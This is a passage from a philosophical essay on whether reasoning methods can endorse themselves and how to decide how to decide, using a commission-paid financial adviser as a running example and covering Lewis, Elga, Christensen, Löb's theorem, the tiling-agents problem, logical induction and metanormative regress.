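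The adviser might object that the research on commissions is about advisers in general, while her reasons for choosing the fund are about the fund. Pasnau takes this kind of objection seriously. If only 10 per cent of the people at a concert bought tickets, a court would hesitate to convict someone in the audience of gatecrashing on that figure alone, though it might accept the word of a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time. But Pasnau finds general statistics less troubling when people use them to decide what to investigate. Even if the adviser won't lower her credence on the basis of what other advisers do, their behaviour gives her a good reason to check the client statements.

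Pasnau also points out that people trust their present selves too much. A lecturer who finds his old notes may know that he was keener and more careful when he wrote them, and still prefer what he thinks today. The adviser may have notes from her training. If she once wrote "too expensive for most people" beside the name of the fund, she will be tempted to attribute it to inexperience. She did know less then, but she also had less to lose by judging the fund correctly, because she had not yet earned any commission.

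## Whether a method of reasoning can endorse itself

The adviser's training notes leave her with two opinions of the fund, the one she held ten years ago and the one she holds today. To choose between them, she could estimate how accurate the method behind each is likely to be. But she needs a method to make that estimate, and each of the two may seem more accurate when she uses it to compare them.

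Two results on this difficulty seem to conflict. Philosophers who study learning from evidence have argued that nobody can stably trust a method if using it leads to the conclusion that a rival method is better. Logicians have proved that no consistent formal system strong enough to do arithmetic can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

### Methods that rate themselves best

Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, imagined a person looking for an *inductive method* to trust, a systematic way of setting one's credences from evidence. People can use such a method to estimate anything uncertain, such as the speed of a racehorse, including how accurate various inductive methods are. Lewis compared this to a newsstand where every consumer magazine ranks the consumer magazines, so a reader can't use the rankings until she has picked a magazine.

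In Lewis's terms, a method $C$ *recommends* a method $C'$ if someone using $C$ would estimate, on the available evidence, that no rival is more accurate than $C'$. A method is *immodest* if it recommends itself:

$$E_C\big[A(C) \mid e\big] \ge E_C\big[A(C') \mid e\big] \quad \text{for every rival } C'$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $e$ is the evidence and $E_C$ is the estimate that a user of $C$ would make.

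Suppose the adviser measures inaccuracy as the rule for the debaters' prizes did, by the square of the distance between a credence and the truth. Someone whose own credence is $p$ will expect a credence of $q$ to have an error of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The expected error is smallest when $q = p$. When the adviser was 0.90 confident in the fund, she would have expected an error of 0.090 from staying there and 0.122 from moving to 0.72. Now that she is at 0.72, she expects an error of 0.202 from staying and 0.234 from moving back. Both credences pass Lewis's test, although they can't both be the right response to her evidence.

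The result depends on how she measures error. If she used plain distance instead of its square, then with a credence of 0.90 she would expect an error of 0.18 from her own credence and only 0.10 from certainty. She would therefore have to recommend certainty over the credence she holds.

Lewis thought that failing the test was a serious fault. If you trust a method and it leads you to estimate that another is more accurate, trusting it means switching to the other. You will have to keep switching unless you reach an immodest method. But passing the test shows very little about a method, since crystal-ball gazing can pass it too. Lewis concluded that immodesty is necessary but not sufficient, and that we have to choose between immodest methods on other grounds.

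The test would still be useful if few methods passed it. Lewis tried it on a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which differ in how cautiously they learn. Each adds $\lambda$ imaginary observations to the real ones, spread evenly over the $k$ possible kinds. If $s_i$ of the $s$ things observed so far were of kind $i$, the chance that the next one will be of that kind is

$$\frac{s_i + \lambda/k}{s + \lambda}$$

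Suppose the adviser has seen one fund from a new firm, and it beat the market. With two possible kinds of fund, $\lambda = 2$ gives the firm's next fund a 2/3 chance of beating the market, and $\lambda = 100$ gives it a chance just over 0.50. With $\lambda = 0$, she would be certain that the next fund will beat the market.

Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample. If everything observed so far has been of one kind, that method is $\lambda = 0$, which makes its user certain after a single observation. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, but he kept the requirement of immodesty and blamed the measure of accuracy. Later work found that if people ignore possibilities their evidence has already excluded when they estimate accuracy, every method in the family is immodest, so the test can't help anyone choose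 between them.

### Rules that make an exception for themselves

Elga (2007) returns to Lewis's magazines in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, later a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). Elga discusses the *conciliatory* view of disagreement, on which you should move at least a little towards the opinion of someone who disagrees with you if you respect their judgement and they have the same evidence. The adviser did this when she and her flat-fee rival both returned to 0.5.

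One objection is that a stubborn opponent would eventually win every argument. You move towards his view, he keeps it, and because you still disagree, you move again. Elga answers that only his initial disagreement is new information. You already know that he never changes his mind, so hearing the same opinion again gives you no reason to move further.

Elga thinks a different objection succeeds. Many good philosophers reject the conciliatory view of disagreement, so by its own standard, anyone who holds it should move away from it. To show why this is incoherent, Elga imagines that the editors of *Consumer Reports* advise readers to buy only toaster X and also to follow the advice in *Smart Shopper*. Readers can't do both, because the editors of *Smart Shopper* recommend only toaster Y.

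Methods of reasoning can conflict in the same way. Suppose method M requires a person who sees lightning and then a rainbow to believe X, while method N requires her to believe Y, which is incompatible with X. Suppose M also requires anyone who sees lightning to switch to N. After she sees both, M requires her to believe X directly and Y by way of N. It wouldn't help if M required only partial confidence in N, because she would then respond to later evidence differently from someone who still fully trusted M.

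Elga adapted this argument from the philosopher Hartry Field and, citing him, restricts it to *fundamental* methods, those that no other method governs. The restriction matters because people often have good reason to change how they judge something. If the adviser switches from relying on her own opinion of funds to relying on a salaried analyst's, she need not be inconsistent, since she may have followed one deeper rule all along, such as "use whichever judge has the better record". But she can't use that rule to conclude that she should replace it with a conflicting one.

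Elga concludes that people should conciliate about most things but not about the conciliatory rule itself. He uses an analogy to defend this exception, which could seem like special pleading. He imagines a reader complaining that *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself first among consumer magazines for 28 years in a row. The editors can reply that they had no choice, because they couldn't sincerely recommend a toaster while recommending a magazine that advised against it.

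This is a good reply to the charge of special pleading, but it gives readers no reason to buy the magazine. The editors of a terrible magazine would also have to rank it first, so the ranking has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the adviser's review of her old files by feel. Consistency would require an adviser to exempt her fundamental rule from criticism whether that rule was "trust long experience over any critic" or "discount convenient conclusions." Meeting this requirement therefore doesn't give her a secure starting point in either case.

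Exempting the rule from itself would have one practical advantage for the adviser. Suppose her colleagues argue that she shouldn't discount convenient conclusions, and she becomes undecided about the rule. If she averages the credence the rule gives her with the one she had before applying it, her credence rises from 0.72 to 0.81. Her commission gives her an incentive to find her colleagues persuasive. The exemption would protect the rule from that pressure, but it would protect a bad rule just as well.

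Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that Elga's defence of the exemption fails and that John Pittard's separate defence fails too. Littlejohn (2020) is more sympathetic, suggesting that if the conciliatory view is right, it may be right to keep conciliating, however objectionable this seems to us.

In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) accepts that the exemption isn't arbitrary but finds it hard to believe. Elga suggests that people should give their rule a credence of 1, yet they reach it by the same fallible thinking they use for any other difficult question in philosophy. If better philosophers reject the rule, someone who remains certain of it has to attribute being right to luck or unusual ability, like the philosopher with seventeen controversial theories. The adviser would have the same difficulty explaining why she could be wrong about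 everything except how to correct herself.

### Mistakes about rationality

We may have reason to treat questions about rationality differently from other questions. Ordinarily, a person can be wrong and still be rational, as when a reliable friend gives her false information. But in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum defends the *Fixed Point Thesis* that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality".

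The thesis covers only truths that people can know without observing the world. Titelbaum gives the example of someone who misreads a napkin and so believes that what Frank wrote on it is a requirement of rationality. In a sense this person has a false belief about rationality, but his only mistake was misreading the handwriting.

Titelbaum compares such truths to those of logic. If one claim entails another, people should be at least as confident of the second as of the first. It would be very odd, for example, to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. Every claim entails every logical truth, so people should be at least as confident of logical truths as of anything else. This requirement about how beliefs fit together therefore also requires people to hold particular beliefs.

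The main argument of *Rationality's Fixed Point* starts from the principle that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. Suppose that rationality requires the adviser to hold some belief, but misleading evidence makes it rational for her to think that the belief is forbidden. If she holds it, she breaks this principle, and if she gives it up, she lacks a belief that rationality requires. So if rationality always leaves people at least one faultless option, no evidence can make it rational for her to be mistaken about the requirement.

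It follows that a person's total evidence can never be misleading about what rationality requires. It also follows, Titelbaum argues, that when two equally able people disagree, the one who originally read the evidence correctly should keep her opinion. This helps the adviser little, since she doesn't know whether she or her rival read it correctly. The thesis also doesn't cover her most important question, which is whether the commission has changed her opinion. That is a fact about her history, and she can't learn it from the principles of rationality alone.

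Claire Field's *It's OK to Make Mistakes* rejects Titelbaum's thesis that there are no rational mistakes about rationality. Field describes three plausible claims that together make rationality inconsistent: people can make rational mistakes about rationality, they shouldn't hold beliefs they think irrational, and the requirements of rationality apply to everyone. Titelbaum solves the puzzle by denying the first claim, but Field argues that this solution can't work.

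### When ideals conflict

Christensen allows that rationality may leave people without a faultless option, and so doesn't need Titelbaum's conclusion. Christensen first considers applying the conciliatory rule to itself. Suppose Connie is certain of the rule and meets an equally good philosopher, Steadman, who is certain that people should ignore such disagreements. She conciliates, lowering her confidence in the rule to 0.5. But she now thinks there is an even chance that she should have ignored him and stayed at 1. If she averages the two recommendations, she moves up to 0.75. She is then more confident that she should have conciliated, so she moves down to 0.625, and so on.

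Brian Weatherson raised the worry that these adjustments would never settle. Matt Weiner replied that they do. If $c$ is Connie's final credence in the conciliatory rule, it must satisfy

$$c = 0.5c + 1(1-c)$$

which gives $c = 2/3$. Christensen finds something wrong with this calculation even so. The more confident Connie is that the rule is correct, the lower the credence in the rule that the calculation gives her, and she can see that this is happening.

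Christensen also points out that Elga's argument assumes that doubts about a rule should affect the beliefs formed by following it. Suppose Connie has used the rule to lower her credence in some philosophical theory from 0.9 to 0.52, and then comes to doubt the rule. She breaks it only if her doubt leads her to raise that credence again. She could consistently stay at 0.52 and keep following a rule she doubts. But this would fit poorly with her reason for adopting the rule, which was that people who doubt their own reasoning should let the doubt affect their beliefs.

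If Elga's argument works, it also works against rules that almost everyone accepts. Suppose you think about a complicated question for ten minutes and reach an answer. You then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have studied the question for a long time and independently come to the opposite conclusion. Surely you should become less confident. But experts might unanimously reject the rule that you should become less confident in such cases, and then following the rule would require you to doubt the rule itself. Christensen thinks this is a reason to suspect the argument.

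Bryan Frances suggests following a conciliatory rule without believing it, on the grounds that it is probably close to the truth. Christensen replies that people who reject the rule don't think it is close to the truth either, so the weaker claim faces the same problem.

Christensen answers that people are subject to two ideals that sometimes conflict. They should take evidence of their own errors seriously and keep their beliefs in line with what they think their evidence supports. Usually they can do both. But when someone gets good evidence against a rule that is in fact correct, she may have to violate one of these ideals whatever she believes. That doesn't show that either ideal is mistaken, or that all her options are equally good.

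To test this answer, Christensen imagines an "Über-rule" that gives the best response to every possible situation. Anyone who wrote it down would find that other experts disputed it, and she could not reasonably be certain that she had got it exactly right. So the best response to her situation, which the Über-rule by definition requires, probably includes some doubt about the rule itself. She may then have to follow it in cases where she thinks it is mistaken. Christensen regards this as regrettable but better than being certain of the rule.

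This is more believable than Elga's exemption, but it has the drawback that Amelia's case brought out, which is that the best beliefs for a person to have may break the laws of probability. Christensen also considers the worry that "conflicting ideals" could become an excuse for any inconsistency, and replies that these conflicts arise only when people think critically about their own thinking. But the adviser does this throughout her audit, so she can't use the restriction to tell whether she has met a real conflict or is making an excuse.

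In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen argues that it can be rational to hold a belief that one thinks irrational. His example is Dara, a student whose professors all hold that only deductive reasoning makes a belief rational. They accept that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate, but deny that they are rational. Dara has good reason to trust his professors, and he also has good reason to believe, from past experience, that his sandwich won't poison him. He can hold both beliefs because, on his professors' theory, thinking that a belief is irrational is no reason to think it false. A conciliatory person who loses faith in conciliation may be in the same position, if her opponents persuade her that rationality is about thinking for oneself rather than accuracy.

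The adviser can't defend her confidence in the fund this way. She worries that the commission has made her belief inaccurate, and a theory that separates rationality from accuracy wouldn't address that worry.

### Löb's theorem

Logicians have found strict limits on what a system of proof can establish about itself, even though a proof seems to offer more than an estimate because a computer can check every step.

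A *formal system* consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving further claims from them. If the system can express enough arithmetic, logicians can code its proofs as numbers, so that some of its statements about numbers are also statements about its own proofs. Let $\Box P$ mean "the system proves P". Someone who trusts the system accepts that if it proves a claim, the claim is true:

$$\Box P \rightarrow P$$

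In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that the system can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ ("if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true") only when it also proves $P$. If a system of this kind could express claims about funds, it could prove "if there is a proof that this fund is the best, then it is the best" only if it also proved that the fund is the best.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence $S$ that amounts to "if the system proves this sentence, then P". Kurt Gödel had already shown how to construct such sentences. Suppose the system proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.

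1. If the system proves $S$, it proves what $S$ amounts to, which is $\Box S \rightarrow P$. It can also check its own proof of $S$, so it proves $\Box S$. Putting these together, it proves $P$. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box S \rightarrow \Box P$.
2. By assumption, the system proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. It therefore proves $\Box S \rightarrow P$.
3. But $\Box S \rightarrow P$ is what $S$ amounts to, so the system has now proved $S$.
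4. Since it has proved $S$, it also proves $\Box S$. From this and step 2, it proves $P$.

If $P$ is an obvious falsehood, such as $0 = 1$, then $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means that the system never proves $P$. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this about itself would also prove that $0 = 1$. So no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency because it can prove anything.

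So a system of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, while Lewis thought that a method that doesn't recommend itself shouldn't be trusted. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of endorsement. Lewis requires only that a method rank at least as high as its rivals by its own standards. At a credence of 0.72, the adviser expects a sizeable error but still thinks any other credence would do worse. Löb's theorem rules out a consistent system's proving, in general, that whatever it proves is true.

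Mathematicians can still prove a system consistent by using a different one with stronger assumptions, but someone who doubts the stronger system will need yet another to prove that one consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is not a reason to think that ordinary arithmetic is unsound.

### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem creates a practical difficulty for a reasoner that acts only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) describes this difficulty for AI systems that could rewrite themselves or build improved versions.

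In the simplest design, a program takes an action only after proving, in a system $T$, that the action will achieve its goal. Suppose it is considering building a successor that follows the same policy, also using $T$, but searches for proofs much faster. The program can't predict exactly what the successor will do, but it can establish from the successor's design that the successor will take an action only if $T$ proves that the action achieves the goal.

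The program now needs to infer "this action achieves the goal" from "$T$ proves that this action achieves the goal", for actions it hasn't examined. By Löb's theorem, it can do so within $T$ only for actions that $T$ already proves will work. It would have to find those proofs itself, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor. The same difficulty arises if the program leaves a decision to its future self.

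The program could approve a successor that used a weaker system. Let $T_1$ be $T$ with the added assumption that whatever $T$ proves is true, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ with the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. A program using $T_3$ can trust a successor using $T_2$, which can trust one using $T_1$, which can trust one using $T$. The series ends there, and at each step the program has had to accept a successor that can prove less than it can.

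Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought that these only partly solved the underlying problem. Too much self-trust also causes problems. Yudkowsky described a program that must press a button on some day, but may wait if it can prove that a later version of itself will press it. If the program fully trusts its later versions, it can reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have proved that a later one will, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

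### Giving up certainty

One participant in an online discussion of the problem of the criterion argued that Löb's theorem has no counterpart for probabilities, so a reasoner that doesn't demand certainty can trust itself and largely avoid this difficulty. The technical work supports much of this claim.

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and colleagues asked whether a reasoner could assign coherent probabilities to every sentence of a language that includes sentences about those same probabilities. They proved that it could, and that it could know its own probabilities as precisely as anyone liked. For any sentence $\varphi$ and any fractions $a$ and $b$,

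$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

The reasoner can't know its probabilities exactly. Consider the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than 1". If the sentence's probability were less than 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain of the sentence, which would make its probability 1. So the probability must be 1. The reasoner is then certain that the probability is above 0.999, or any other given number below 1, but also certain that it is below 1. The reasoner is therefore wrong about itself, though by less than any amount we could state. Allowing this error is enough to avoid the contradiction.

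But the paper proves only that such probabilities exist, and no computer program could calculate them. Benja Fallenstein showed in 2014 that this kind of probabilistic reasoning is also vulnerable to the paradox of the button. A reasoner can therefore have very accurate beliefs about its own probabilities and still be wrong to leave decisions to its later self.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, describes a program that can calculate probabilities for mathematical claims, though far too slowly for practical use. The program treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.7. Every day, a separate process adds newly proved claims, and simple trading programs look for mispriced shares. The market sets its prices so that no trading program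 that can calculate its trades reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Several kinds of self-trust follow from this requirement. Roughly, if $P_n$ is the program's credence on day $n$ and $P_m$ its credence on some later day, then in the long run

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

On the assumption that it will later be more than 0.8 confident in a claim, the program is already at least about 0.8 confident in it. If it regularly priced such claims at 0.6, a trader could buy shares on that condition and sell them at a profit when the price rose. The formal theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold to avoid paradoxes like the one about the sentence that states its own probability is less than 1.

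The program also comes to trust the axioms it works from without proving them consistent. It becomes almost certain that no proof up to a given length will derive a contradiction from them, and this length can increase extremely fast. But its credence that no proof of any length will do so settles strictly between 0 and 1. This fits the claim that a reasoner can trust itself if it gives up certainty.

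The claim is less convincing as a solution to the problem of approving a successor. The self-trust in *Logical Induction* concerns beliefs, and the program achieves it only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked when a program should *act* on its trust in a successor, and they left this question open for programs that reason with probabilities. A reasoner that gives up certainty avoids the direct conflict with Löb's theorem, but it still needs a safe rule for handing over decisions.

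### Reward and self-endorsement

None of these results deals with a systematic slant introduced by reward. The adviser's credences of 0.90 and 0.72 both passed Lewis's test, which doesn't depend on how she came to hold them. Löb's theorem applies whether people chose a system's axioms because they were true or because someone paid them to. If the adviser added the axiom "this fund is the best" to a formal system, she could prove in one line that the fund was the best, and Löb's theorem would not rule out that proof.

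*Logical Induction* comes closest to correcting a slant, because traders who make bad bets lose money and eventually their influence on prices. If one trader always bought shares in convenient claims, whatever the evidence, it would run out of money as more of those claims turned out to be false, and prices would recover.

The adviser's commission is like a trader whose money never runs out. It pays her every year whether her clients gain or lose, so her mistakes don't weaken its influence on her. The market also learns only from claims that somebody eventually settles. Her clients' returns may show whether the fund was a good choice, but nothing will show whether she would have believed in it without the commission.

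## Deciding how to decide

The adviser can't stop her commission from influencing her, but she can give it up. Suppose the flat-fee firm offers her a job and wants an answer by Friday. Her choice of employer also determines the incentives under which she will form her opinions for years, just as a client's choice of adviser determines the incentives behind the advice. When she was only deciding what to believe, she could settle for a credence of 0.72, or even a range, but now she has to either accept the job or turn it down.

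She needs a method for deciding, and she seems to need another method to choose the first. This is partly because she has to decide how much thought the offer deserves, which also takes thought. She may also be unsure which rule to follow when she doesn't know how a choice will turn out, and then she needs a rule for choosing between rules.

### The cost of thinking

In 1967, Leonard Savage noticed a flaw in modern decision theory, which he had helped found. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know. Someone betting on a remote digit of pi would therefore have to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

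Trying to fix this by thinking only for as long as it is worth the time and effort leads to a regress, as Thorstad (2022) shows in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. The paper's example is someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can pick a sum at once, or first choose a method for working it out, or spend time choosing between methods, or between ways of choosing methods. If the first description of her problem was incomplete because it left out the time and effort of deliberating, every later description is incomplete for the same reason.

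The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that a regress of this kind refuted any theory on which intelligent action has to come from intelligent planning. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that a regress is vicious only if the decision never settles. If the decision reached at some level would stay the same at every higher level, nobody needs to work through those levels.

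Mongin adapts an example from his 1988 work with Bernard Walliser. A firm has to decide how many workers to hire, and it pays programmers the same wage as the workers to find the best hiring rule. If $e$ is the wage, $r$ the rule, $U$ the profit before paying the programmers and $C$ their pay, the firm should choose the rule that gives

$$\max_r \big[U(e, r(e)) - C(e, r)\big]$$

Mongin assumes that a rule costs more when it contains more different answers. Suppose it is best to hire 10 workers when wages are low and 6 when they are high. A rule with both answers looks ideal if the programmers' pay is left out. But when wages are low, "always hire 10" gives the same answer more cheaply, and when wages are high, so does "always hire 6". Using the first of these when wages are low and the second when they are high is itself a rule with two answers, so a cheaper rule replaces it at the next level.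 This continues without end, because each calculation leaves out its own cost, which only the next one includes.

This result depends on the assumption about costs. If the same number of workers were best at every wage, the regress would stop immediately. The result could also change if the wage did not affect the costs at every level. A firm could decide to optimise for two levels and then keep whatever it had, but it would no longer be optimising. Mongin argues, but does not prove, that optimising is sometimes irrational.

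Economists often object that real people never reason through so many levels. Mongin replies that the objection doesn't help anyone who believes people optimise. People who optimise only up to the third level may not be optimising at all. To show that they are, the economist has to say something about the costs at the fourth.

### Closing the hierarchy

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, is more optimistic. You might be offered a choice between \$100 and a payment that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and \$200 if it isn't. You can see the number, so in one sense you know everything that determines the payment, but you still don't know how much it will be. You could guess, start calculating or buy a book of methods. Each option brings its own uncertainty, such as how long the calculation will take, and there may be ways to reduce that too.

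Lipman asks whether a list of options could ever be complete. Let $U(O)$ be a person's uncertainty about the options in a set $O$, and let $D(U(O))$ be all the options she has once we include every way of reducing that uncertainty. The list is complete if

$$O = D(U(O))$$

Mathematicians call such a set a *fixed point*, because applying the operation again leaves it unchanged.

We could try to build this set in levels, starting with simple actions, then adding ways of choosing between them, then ways of choosing between those, with a level for every whole number. Usually this isn't enough. For example, the adviser could follow a procedure in which she asks one question about her job options, then one about her ways of choosing between them, then one about the next level up, without ever stopping. This procedure draws on every level, so it doesn't belong to any of them.

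Lipman shows that the whole-number levels are enough under three restrictions. Each calculation must have a finite number of possible results, each procedure must have a limit on its number of steps, and each calculation must draw on information from only a finite number of levels. The adviser's Friday deadline plausibly guarantees the limit on steps.

Without these restrictions, we can add a level above all the whole-number ones, then another above that, and so on. Lipman proves that the set eventually stops growing if there is some ceiling, possibly infinite, on how much information one calculation can use, and if adding options never changes how the person sees the ones she already had.

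Once the list is complete, the person chooses whatever looks best to her, since every way of improving her view is already on it. Economists can therefore consistently describe a limited reasoner as choosing optimally. She doesn't have to work through the levels, because they are part of the economist's construction and not of her thinking. But the proof doesn't show how to find the complete list, and Lipman takes the person's perceptions as given, while accepting that they "may be far from correct".

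This is a serious limitation for the adviser. Her perceptions include the belief that another evening's thought about the job would be wasted. If the commission makes staying look obviously right, further thought will seem pointless, and a quick refusal will count as her optimal choice.

Thorstad objects to using such models to define rational action, partly because real people don't face problems with infinitely many levels. He also thinks we should assess each level separately, which these models fail to do. His example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. It may be reasonable to accept quick guesses in general, because checking them all would take too long, but this guess was still bad reasoning. If a sensible policy made every answer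 it produced rational, we couldn't criticise the guess. On Thorstad's view, the adviser could be right to stop thinking on Thursday night and still be wrong about the job.

### Solomon and the book

The adviser's second difficulty is that people disagree about how to act under uncertainty, as they do about morality, and she may find more than one view plausible. She would still face this difficulty if she had unlimited time to think.

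Sepielli (2014), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do…*, imagines a judge, Solomon, who has to decide whether to jail a murderer. Punishing the man won't prevent any future crime. Solomon thinks that retribution is probably a sufficient reason for punishment, though a weak one. But if it is no reason at all, jailing the man would be horribly wrong. Solomon consults a book, which advises people who are unsure about morality to give extra weight to views on which more is at stake, and this would mean freeing the man. Solomon thinks the advice is crazy, decides that he should do whatever is most probably right, and jails the man.

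It is hard to know how the book's author should respond. If she says that Solomon acted irrationally because her rule is correct, he could ask why she didn't simply tell him which moral theory was correct. She wrote the book for people who don't know which moral theory is correct, and Solomon also doesn't know whether her rule is correct.

In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli considers how anyone in this position manages to act. He distinguishes conscious uncertainty, which leaves a person feeling lost, from the kind we have about anything we wouldn't bet our lives on. He has the second kind about the names of a guitar's strings, but he can play a chord without thinking. On a banjo he is consciously uncertain and has to work the chord out. People need a rule only when they are consciously uncertain, and conscious uncertainty runs out after a level or two, so the regress stops.

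Sepielli doesn't think this makes the action any safer. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a medicine is safe for your child, then drinks a large coffee, feels confident and writes the prescription. You would hardly find this more reassuring than if she had written it while still unsure. A commission could remove the adviser's doubts in the same way.

He still thinks it is worth going up a level. Someone who acts without settling her doubts usually relies on some rule she hasn't noticed, such as doing whatever seems most likely to be right. Once she notices it, she can compare it with alternatives and give some weight to each one she finds plausible, which is better than ignoring the others. She will eventually have to act with some doubts unsettled, but by then she will have considered more possibilities. This is sensible advice, though it gives her no place to stop.

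### Two rules and a job offer

In some cases she could, in principle, carry this process through to the end. Suppose the adviser scores her options from 0 to 10 by how good they would be overall. Staying where she is scores 7 for certain. Moving has a 0.6 chance of going well, which would score 10, and a 0.4 chance of going badly, which would score 0.

She finds two rules plausible. The *averaging rule* multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results, so moving scores $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. The *follow-the-favourite rule* treats the most probable possibility as if it were certain, so moving scores 10. Her credence is 0.7 in the averaging rule and 0.3 in the other. She should stay if the averaging rule is right and move if the other is.

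Now she is unsure which rule is right, so she applies both to that uncertainty. Averaging 6 and 10 with her weights gives $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 10 = 7.2$. Her favourite rule is averaging, which gave 6, so follow-the-favourite now gives 6. The pair (6, 10) has become (7.2, 6), and she can repeat the process as often as she likes.

| Level | Averaging | Follow-the-favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (stay) | 10 (move) |
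| 2 | 7.2 (move) | 6 (stay) |
| 3 | 6.84 (stay) | 7.2 (move) |
| 4 | 6.95 (stay) | 6.84 (stay) |
| No end | 6.92 (stay) | 6.92 (stay) |

If $x$ is the averaging score and $y$ the other, each step replaces $x$ with $0.7x + 0.3y$, and $y$ with the old $x$. The gap between them therefore shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size each time and changes direction. The quantity $x + 0.3y$ stays at 9 throughout, so the score on which both rules settle must satisfy

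$$s + 0.3s = 9$$

which gives $s = 9/1.3$, or about 6.92. This is just below 7, so she should stay.

The table also shows the danger of stopping early. If she had followed the averaging rule at the second level, she would have moved. If staying had scored exactly $9/1.3$, the two rules would have given different answers at every finite level, even though the options are equally good in the limit.

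### When the scores settle

Philip Trammell has proved that scores settle like this for any finite number of options, under certain conditions. The person must spread her credence over a finite number of rules. Each rule must be able to score every option, and small changes in the scores it starts from must change the result only slightly. She must treat which rule is correct as the same question at every level, so that her weights stay the same. Whenever the rules disagree about an option, its final score must lie strictly between their highest and lowest scores for it. In a second theorem, Trammell drops the requirements about small changes and constant weights, but the levels may then have to continue beyond the whole numbers, as Lipman's did.

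Follow-the-favourite doesn't fully meet the last condition, because it always returns one of the scores it began with, which may be the highest or the lowest. The adviser's scores still converge because averaging always gives a score between those two. Trammell points out that the proof can be adapted to allow one such rule.

But a stubborn rule can determine the result. Suppose another job has a 0.99 chance of scoring 10 and a 0.01 chance of scoring 0, while staying scores only 1. The adviser gives a credence of 0.99 to averaging and 0.01 to a rule that judges every option by its worst possible result. Under the worst-case rule the job scores 0 at every level, and under averaging it loses 1 per cent of its score each time. After 230 levels its averaging score is below 1, and it keeps falling towards 0. She would have to turn down an excellent job because of a rule she almost entirely rejects.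 If she also gave some credence to a rule that judges options by their best possible result, the job's scores would range from 0 to 10 at every level. Trammell regards both as real problems, and admits to being unable to rule out stubborn rules completely.

All of this assumes that a point under one rule is worth the same as a point under the other. At the first level, moving scored 1 point lower than staying under the averaging rule and 3 points higher under follow-the-favourite. The weighted average of these differences is $0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 3 = 0.2$, so moving scored higher at the second level. If points under follow-the-favourite were worth half as much, the average would be $-0.25$ and staying would score higher.

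In this example both rules start from the same scores, so a common scale is at least natural. Moral theories often lack one. It is hard to compare the badness of a broken promise, on a theory that forbids it, with the badness of a lost year of happiness, on a theory that counts only happiness. If the theories merely rank the options, there is nothing to average, though follow-the-favourite still works. Even when the theories give numbers, the process may never settle. William MacAskill devised a case in which rescaling the scores after every round makes two options swap places for ever. Trammell avoids this by defining every score as the one the option would finally have if the person knew that the rule was correct, which puts all the scores on one scale. That solves the mathematical problem, but someone who doubts that the rules share a scale can reject the definition.

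### Rules that apply to people who reject them

Brian Weatherson would say that the adviser has no reason to calculate 6.92. On his view, uncertainty about which moral theory or decision rule is correct doesn't change what a person ought to do, so the adviser's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are irrelevant. If averaging is the correct rule, she ought to stay, because moving scores 6, and if follow-the-favourite is correct, she ought to move.

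Philosophers call this *normative externalism*, and it has some hard consequences. Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* describes a person persuaded by good arguments that eating factory-farmed meat is almost certainly a serious wrong. If eating it is in fact permissible, and slightly better for her than any other diet, then on Weatherson's view she ought to eat it. The view may seem useless to someone who can't tell which theory is true. Weatherson answers that anyone who offers a theory will have to judge people who sincerely reject it, and that if we must hold people to some standard they don't accept, we might as well start with the first one.

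The adviser's other doubts can still matter on Weatherson's view. Whether the new job will go well and whether her commission has affected her judgement are both questions of fact, and an externalist can agree that her uncertainty about them should affect what she does.

Tarsney accepts part of Weatherson's case. If a rule could apply only to people who believe it, someone who was uncertain about the rules at every level could never reach one that permitted her to do anything, so no choice would be rational for her. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they accept it. But that rule need not be a moral theory. Tarsney proposes the *enkratic principle*, which roughly requires people to act on their beliefs about what they have most reason to do. The person who thinks eating meat is probably a serious wrong should therefore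 avoid it, even if she is mistaken.

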